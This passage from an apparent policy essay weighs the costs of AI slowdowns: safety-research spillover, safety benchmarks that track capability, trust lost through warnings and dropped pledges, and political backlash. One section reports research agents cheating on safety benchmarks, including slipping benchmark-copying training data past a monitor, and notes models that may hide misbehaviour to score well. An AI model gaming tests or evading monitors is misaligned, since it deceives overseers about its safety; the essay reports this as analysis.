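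Another commenter concluded that if the method was inevitable, developing it for safety had made no difference either way. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." That applies to harm as well as benefit, so if safety researchers developed training on human feedback two years early, they deserve credit for two extra years of research that built on it and blame for two extra years of commercial use.

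The evidence fits a speedup of weeks better than one of years, although neither estimate fully captures the effect of drawing Google and Microsoft into a race. Today the case matters mainly as a precedent, because every major developer knows the method. Companies still train models on preferences, often using AI raters instead of people and simpler algorithms that need no separate reward model. Since 2024, they have also made large gains with reinforcement learning that relies little on human preferences, using tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

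### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Both steps of the test depend on good metrics, and many safety metrics turn out to measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined the benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures how the models differ. This score accounted for 71% of the variation between the models.

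They then ranked the same models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The table gives some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

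| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Avoiding stereotypes when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
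| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that helps with biological weapons | −0.88 |

The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Another measure, which captures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, correlated with accuracy at just 0.20.

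These correlations don't show whether safety work spills over into capabilities. A correlation of 0.8 suggests that a company can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. It doesn't show that raising the score by other means makes the model more capable. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. Resistance to jailbreaks is only weakly correlated with general ability, but a company that achieves it may be able to sell a model that it would otherwise have kept back. The correlations help researchers choose a safety metric for the first step of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, but researchers still have to carry out the second step.

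Ren and colleagues advise funders that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable, because ordinary commercial progress will probably deal with much of any problem that shrinks. They also want anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, because they found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to these correlations.

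Later work supports some of these findings and complicates others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Ranking the models by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, gave results closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. The study also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly with each other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) similarly found that, apart from three jailbreak benchmarks, many of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found largely distinct from capability were only weakly related to each other. Researchers therefore have to specify which safety property a method improves,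 because "safety" and capability are not single quantities that can simply be compared.

The correlations are also less stable than two decimal places suggest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether the recorded actions of an AI agent were unsafe. The benchmark's headline score correlated at 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated with the same test at 0.85 when nine models were tested, but at only 0.16 later, with 20. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is not much larger, so their moderate correlations could shift too, though an extreme one such as −0.88 is unlikely to disappear.

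More capable models aren't automatically safer, either. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several other benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. Capability gains from safety work could make problems like these worse, even if they improve scores on a benchmark like TruthfulQA.

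### Evaluations that become training targets

Once researchers publish an evaluation, developers can train models to do better on it. This is welcome if the evaluation measures whether a model refuses to help with an attack, but less so if it measures a dangerous ability. For example, governments can use a test of whether AI can carry out AI research as a warning about automation, but companies can also use it as a precise goal.

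GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was created to help researchers study how people can supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves. But its correlation with capability was 0.78, and it is the same graduate-level science test that Epoch AI used to compare DeepSeek's R1 with smaller copies. Wang and colleagues also use it to measure capability. This gives companies a reason to try to raise their GPQA scores, though it doesn't prove that they trained on its questions.

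In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately used safety evaluations as training targets. They had AI agents look for training methods that improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks, without showing the agents the test questions. For each problem, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another one secret to check the results. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

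Some agents tried to cheat anyway, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In ten of these, an agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get the data past the monitor. None of the ten produced a top-three result on a problem. But a company under pressure to release a model may check less carefully, and a high safety score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave.

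### Safety research done by AI

The same study is relevant to a larger question that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised in April, which is whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up the development of new models. If it can, a six-month pause might allow as much safety work as several years at the old pace. If AI speeds up capability research more, safety will fall further behind, even if no safety project advances capabilities.

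Chen and colleagues had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel on one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score, then tried again for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. For example, a method that raised a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 closed half the gap.

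The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, including on the secret benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

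To protect the models' usefulness, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They were checking for losses of capability rather than the gains that would indicate spillover, but their results still give some evidence about it. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten failures and mathematics scores for seven, but scores for following instructions fell for all ten, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Even these drops passed, because with so few test questions the check could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. A moderate gain would have been similarly hard to tell from chance, so the study shows no obvious spillover but could have missed some.

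The system that found these methods is easier to repurpose than the methods themselves. If someone replaced the safety score with a capability score, the same agents could search for ways to make models stronger. Capability researchers already use AI heavily, so they may not learn much from the design. But a law that limited automated AI research and exempted safety work would have to include checks on what the agents are optimising.

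Even the choice of safety problem can create spillover. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers. People will need to solve this problem to control AI that is smarter than they are, but companies will also need to solve it to keep improving models that have surpassed the people training them.

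Chen and colleagues also tested a newer and stronger model. In about 60 hours, an agent based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. The agent needed only about 2,400 training examples, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat model. If safety training comes to need this little time and data, companies will have less reason to skip it and will be able to release a finished model sooner.

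These successes involve failures that researchers can already measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. An agent can tell at once whether it has made a program faster, but when it tries to make a model honest, the model may score well because it has learned to hide its misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow.

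Nobody yet knows how large this difference is. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies test AI on both safety and capability research tasks, and survey staff in both areas about how much time AI saves them. Anyone who expects a pause to produce a burst of automated safety research should ask for these figures first.

### Why some spillover may be worth accepting

Christiano argues that safety research should usually contribute little to AI capabilities compared with commercial research, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to make AI more capable. He accepts that the details of a particular case can show otherwise.

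Companies are also more likely to adopt safety methods that improve their products. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves want researchers to lower the cost of safety features so that developers will include them. It would be hard to persuade a product team to use a method that lowers instruction-following scores by ten points, as several of the automated ones did. Funders who insist on no spillover could therefore end up funding methods that hardly anyone uses.

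But it doesn't follow that safety researchers should work on capabilities to study more advanced models. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require capabilities work, and that safety researchers can wait for others to make those advances and then use them. This reply is convincing where commercial researchers are already close to the same result, but weaker where a safety problem appears only in models that nobody has built yet.

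Most safety projects probably speed up capabilities too little to justify a long review. The exceptions are likely to be methods that remove an obstacle to selling AI or make training much cheaper, so reviewers should focus on those.

### Questions to ask before starting or publishing

A researcher or funder can ask most of these questions before the work begins, and should ask them again before publishing:

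- What does the method change if everything else about the model stays the same? Compare versions with and without it on the safety metric, on general capability and on what users prefer. Report how large a capability gain the experiment could have missed.
- Would the safety score rise anyway as models improve? If it correlates strongly with capability, choose a better metric or a problem that persists in stronger models.
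- Who else would do this work, and when? A named team with a similar project is better evidence than a general belief that progress is inevitable. If the answer is "someone, two years later", count both the safety benefits and the spillover for those two years.
- How much time could the spillover cost? The Institute for Progress's figures imply that a doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. By that rough conversion, a method that lets every frontier company train the same model with 10% less compute brings AI forward by about two weeks.
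- Does the safety benefit depend on wide adoption? If every developer needs the method, publishing it makes sense despite some spillover. If only a few security teams need it, the researcher can share it with them privately.
- Could developers train on the evaluation? Researchers can publish the results and a few examples, keep most of the tasks secret and hold back a second version to check suspicious scores.
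- Could someone use an automated research system for capability work by changing the score? If so, decide who gets access to it and who inspects its goals.
- If the work takes place during a pause, when may the company use it to strengthen its next model? If it may do so on the day the pause ends, count any spillover as part of the overhang.

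## Judging the cost to trust

Anyone who asks for a slowdown today may need to ask again when the danger is greater, and by then people may have stopped listening. Trust can be lost when a warning seems not to come true, when a company breaks a pledge, or when a warning appears to serve the person giving it. Each risk deserves its own estimate because the remedies differ. A campaigner can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but that won't restore trust lost through a broken pledge.

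### Two models that their makers held back

People who hear a warning and then see nothing happen have a reason to take the next one less seriously. In AI, the usual example is GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and spam, and published a much smaller version instead. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. In many headlines, this became a claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

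Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others pointed out that Photoshop had already made fake media possible and society had coped. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8% of the full size and the next about a quarter. A half-size version followed in August and the full model in November. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported that its research partners had confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles, but that it had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. Five other groups had meanwhile replicated the full model.

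The danger was real, but it came later than many people had expected. In 2024, OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns linked to several countries had used its much stronger models but had not reached many people.

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Mythos Preview, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

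Critics were divided again. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the restriction to OpenAI's earlier strategy and concluded that the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". Mashable reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Mythos was "nowhere near as scary" as it had first seemed. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of critical systems, told Mashable that Anthropic's marketing played down how much expertise an attacker would still need.

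Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Verifying and patching them had become the bottleneck. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models.

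If Schneier is right about the other models, holding back Mythos protected the world less than Anthropic implied. But the general danger would be greater, since attackers could use those models instead. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in supports the warning that frontier models can attack real companies, but it doesn't show whether Mythos was exceptional.

So far, the Mythos warning has held up better than the one about GPT-2. It is also easier to check, because a vulnerability either exists or doesn't, while the harm from fake text depended on what millions of people would do with it. But outsiders can check the Mythos warning only if Anthropic publishes the details once the flaws are fixed.

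### Why a successful warning can look mistaken

If Anthropic's partners repair their software in time, the attacks may never come, and people may conclude that the warning was hype. Suppose someone initially thinks a warning is as likely to be right as wrong. If it's wrong, no harm follows. If it's right, harm follows 80% of the time when nobody acts, but only 10% of the time when people take precautions. Now suppose that no harm follows:

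- If nobody acted, the observer should lower their belief in the warning from 50% to about 17%.
- If people took precautions, they should lower it only to about 47%.

An observer who doesn't know about the precautions will lower their estimate to 17%, even though the evidence barely justifies any change. People made the same kind of mistake about the millennium bug. Programmers spent years repairing computers that stored only the last two digits of the year, very little failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been invented.

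The same reasoning gives an excuse to anyone who issued a bad warning, so it needs a test. The best test is to look at places where nobody took precautions. Italy did much less than the United States to prepare for the millennium bug and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American work was unnecessary.

GPT-2 also fails this test. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own full-size copy, so anyone could use a similar model for more than two months before OpenAI released the original. No wave of misuse followed, so OpenAI's caution can't explain the absence of one, though two months is a short trial.

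For Mythos, one could compare software that the partners have patched with software they haven't. If attackers leave the unpatched flaws alone even after comparable models become widely available, Anthropic exaggerated. Anyone who issues a warning can make such checks easier by recording beforehand what they expect to happen, and by when, if nobody acts.

### What tornado warnings suggest

The effect of false alarms on later behaviour is hard to study in AI because there have been few warnings and there is no agreement on which were false. Tornado warnings offer much better data. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were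 more common. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio (a typical difference between areas) increased expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%.

False alarms therefore weakened later warnings but did not make them useless. Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of warning people earlier. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives just by issuing more or fewer warnings.

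Other researchers are less worried. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter. Casualty figures reflect what people did rather than what they told a survey, but they also depend on factors such as housing, whose effects are hard to separate from those of false alarms.

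Tornado warnings and AI warnings differ in several ways:

- A tornado arrives or fails to arrive within about an hour. A warning about AI may cover ten years, so people may lose patience before anyone can say whether it was right.
- Taking shelter costs a few minutes, while a six-month pause may cost a company its lead. People will probably tolerate fewer false alarms when each response is so expensive.
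- One agency issues the tornado warnings. In AI, people may blame everyone who warns for the mistakes of a few, or they may ignore the failures of speakers they had never heard of.

A probability can also sound like a prediction. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If he means something close to 10%, he thinks there is an almost 90% chance that this won't happen. Humanity's survival to 2036 would then be weak evidence against his estimate, but most people are unlikely to remember the percentage.

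*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to discuss extreme risks in public, argues that even a small probability of enormous harm justifies attention. This is a good reason to investigate a danger early but a weaker reason to demand a pause each time, because the tornado figures suggest that each demand that looks mistaken makes the next a little less effective.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

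A pledge can fail even when the danger is as serious as the company thought. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train models whose dangers exceeded its safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that under the old policy, once a model reached a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses.

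Anthropic's main reason was its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

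Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which cites the *TIME* article. Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with some external review.

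Some reactions were harsh. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought all such commitments from AI companies were worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI say they were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new reports and roadmap, which they thought would make the company more transparent, though the information would still come largely from the company itself. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

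Anthropic knew about competition well before 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta were already racing when it made the pledge, yet its original policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. Anthropic could have included a condition about ordinary competitors from the start, which would have made the pledge sound less impressive but let the company keep it.

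### Breaking a pledge or keeping it too long

Keeping a pledge has drawbacks too. If a company stops development until its safeguards are adequate, as it promised, the pause no longer slows frontier AI development once a rival catches up, but the company keeps falling further behind. Rivals and governments should doubt such a pledge from the beginning, because the company will be increasingly tempted to break it once the pause no longer slows the frontier.

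Some of the benefit remains, however, if the company's own AI systems are a separate source of danger, as in Gan's model of three racing companies. Stopping removes that danger even after a rival has overtaken the company. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when most of the risk comes from whoever is ahead.

The company must weigh this against the loss of trust in its later promises. Suppose breaking the pledge lowers the chance that a rival trusts a later offer to pause together from 60% to 40%, and that such a pause would delay the frontier by six months. The lost trust then reduces the expected delay by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. If keeping the pledge would delay the frontier by another three months, the company should keep it. If the company has already lost its lead and the risk depends only on the most advanced model, keeping the pledge brings no comparable benefit, and breaking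 it may be justified despite the lost trust. These numbers are invented, but anyone who defends or criticises a broken pledge implicitly makes a similar estimate.

The damage to trust also depends on who relied on the pledge. Employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and legislators may have thought that a voluntary promise made a law less urgent. Those legislators lose a promise they trusted, but they also learn that they need the law.

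Anthropic still delayed a training run in November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, but nobody could have relied on that delay in advance. *Racing to Ruin* and its companion model suggest that a rival will slow down only if it expects the other company to do the same, and the rival has little basis for expecting a pause that depends on the company's judgment at the time. Anthropic has also kept changing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose changelog lists four further revisions between April and July. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but outsiders then have to keep checking what it still promises.

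### Warnings that serve the speaker

Even an accurate warning can reduce trust if people think the speaker gains from it. Flux asks why the people who build and sell AI are leading the call to worry about extinction. One answer it offers is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is far easier for these companies than dealing with the harms their products already cause.

The companies could also benefit from publicity, since warning that a model might bring down civilisation can make it sound worth buying. Or they might want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or exemptions from competition law. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to such hype in his letter *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*. He wants people in AI to speak truthfully about harms as well as benefits, but fears that populist anger will lead to laws that hamper AI.

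Some evidence supports the charge. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview both attracted far more attention because their makers held them back. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic had little to lose from the delay as long as its model outperformed the competition, since the company could build interest while preparing the release.

But the motive is a less convincing explanation of the whole debate. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Academics with no AI products to sell have given similar warnings. A company that tells governments its products may be catastrophic also invites restrictions, and in the summer of 2026 the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

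Some people make sacrifices to give a warning. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that none of the companies was acting responsibly. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, notes that he expressly denied that his statement was a marketing ploy, and that some commentators didn't believe him. Suspicion of the companies can therefore spread to their critics.

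A warning can be true even when the company issuing it has an ulterior motive, but the motive makes it weaker evidence. If the company would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, the public learns nothing about the danger from it. It makes sense to give more weight to people who lose by speaking and to tests that others can repeat. Companies can help by letting independent evaluators publish findings the company would rather keep private.

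### Trust and concern in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, few Americans trusted the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot.

Yet in the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must have held both views, since 73% and 74% add up to 147%. Distrust of the companies did not stop these people from fearing what the companies were warning about. It may even have made them more afraid, if they thought the companies were being careless with a dangerous technology.

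Distrust hasn't made slowdowns unpopular either. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by The Straits Times, 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Some 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports a preference for slowing AI development without stopping it.

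Bostrom worries that people who call for a pause lose their credibility when nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause that did not happen, and no catastrophe had followed by 2026. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Pew had also measured 52% in the summer of 2023, so public concern had not fallen in the three years since.

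This is reassuring, but people can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it. None of these polls asked whether people believed the letter's signatories less than before. Officials and company boards also matter more than the average voter for many slowdowns, and they may remember longer. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

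### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Warnings about extinction could also lose the trust of people who care more about discrimination, job losses or deepfakes. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering and asked people to stop talking about doomsday while AI posed risks today. If such warnings did draw attention away from other harms, that would be a downside of campaigning for a pause.

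Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

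The headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them even rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms.

One exception came from the second experiment, in which readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Throughout, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

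The experiments make it unlikely that reading about extinction quickly crowds out other worries. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, or about legislators and funders who have to divide limited time and money. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post on the public debate of 2023, concluded that it probably hadn't drawn attention away from current harms.

A campaign may still choose the wrong danger to emphasise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for organisations that run or study public campaigns, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth and don't see how the story involves them. Nearer harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health raise more concern.

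The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH fits this pattern. In October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A campaign that wants wide support could therefore talk about hacking, as long as its proposal would reduce hacking. If the campaign hides that its real aim is to prevent extinction, people could accuse it of dishonesty, as they already accuse the companies.

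### Why Altman's dismissal is a weak example

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, including Helen Toner, left the board. Some commentators took this as proof that safety advocates who try to slow AI lose their credibility and influence.

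But when the board announced Altman's firing, it accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the directors and did not say it wanted to slow AI. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the decision resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

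OpenAI never released the full report, and the company had an interest in playing down safety concerns. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of the background, at least for her. But neither account describes an attempt to pause training or delay a model.

The episode is better evidence about what happens when a drastic decision is poorly explained. The directors gave the public one vague sentence, and other people attributed a motive to them. Safety advocates may have lost some trust over a slowdown that nobody had attempted.

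### Estimating the loss for a planned slowdown

An evaluator can estimate how much a measure will damage trust by asking whose trust later measures will depend on and how this one could disappoint those people. In the invented case, a company pauses for six months without an incident to justify it. If it predicts a disaster, the six months will almost certainly pass without one, and the pause will look like a false alarm. The company could instead announce specific safety and security work, so that outsiders can later check whether it was done.

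The fixed date makes the company's pledge easier to keep than a promise to wait until AI is safe. But the company may want to resume early when its American rival draws level after three months, so it should decide before announcing the pause whether it would accept losing its lead. If not, it can promise a three-month pause instead, or state openly that it will resume if a rival overtakes it. Critics will probably look for a commercial motive and may suspect that the next model was late, so the company should also publish how much money and staff time it is moving to safety.

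## Anticipating political backlash and restrictions that last too long

A push to slow AI can provoke opponents who then block even modest safety rules, or it can succeed and leave a restriction in place long after the reason for it has gone. Estimating the risk of backlash requires knowing how much opposition safety rules would face anyway, because AI companies also fight laws that have nothing to do with slowing AI.

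### California's safety bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The bill would not have required companies to stop or slow training.

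Opponents still treated the bill as a threat to AI development. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Californian Democrats in Congress. Some critics warned that developers could go to prison over false statements in their safety paperwork. Others warned that nobody would release open models if developers were liable for what strangers did with them. In August, Wiener made several concessions, including dropping the criminal penalties and a planned new regulator. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but most of the other opponents did not change their minds. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

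A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits. This sequence of events fits two explanations. The first bill may have been too demanding and so delayed legislation by a year, or it may have made a transparency law look like a reasonable compromise.

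### Leading the Future and the state laws

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's funding at $125 million. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the group copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach of raising a very large sum and using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules and support friendly ones in both parties.

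*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) explains that the group wants federal rules to replace state ones. Earlier in 2025, President Trump's tax bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, without a federal standard to replace them. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt" and asked for a national transparency requirement instead, according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

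People who want to slow AI are only partly responsible for this. Struyk (2025), in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*, notes that the moratorium would have covered state laws against discrimination in hiring and non-consensual explicit deepfakes. Companies would have had a reason to resist fifty sets of rules even if nobody had proposed a pause. But warnings about AI did give the companies' allies something easy to attack. David Sacks used the phrase "doomer cult" for people who, in his view, wanted restrictive rules and exaggerated future job losses.

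The White House reacted to the September 2026 calls in much the same way. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would lose the race to China if it rushed to regulate. Sacks told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but to stop pretending they needed permission. So the administration objected more to binding rules than to companies restraining themselves.

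Trump had resisted such rules before September, so the calls can't have reduced support in the White House by much. Later that month he even signed an accord on AI safeguards with the leaders of the largest technology companies. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

### What the 2026 elections showed

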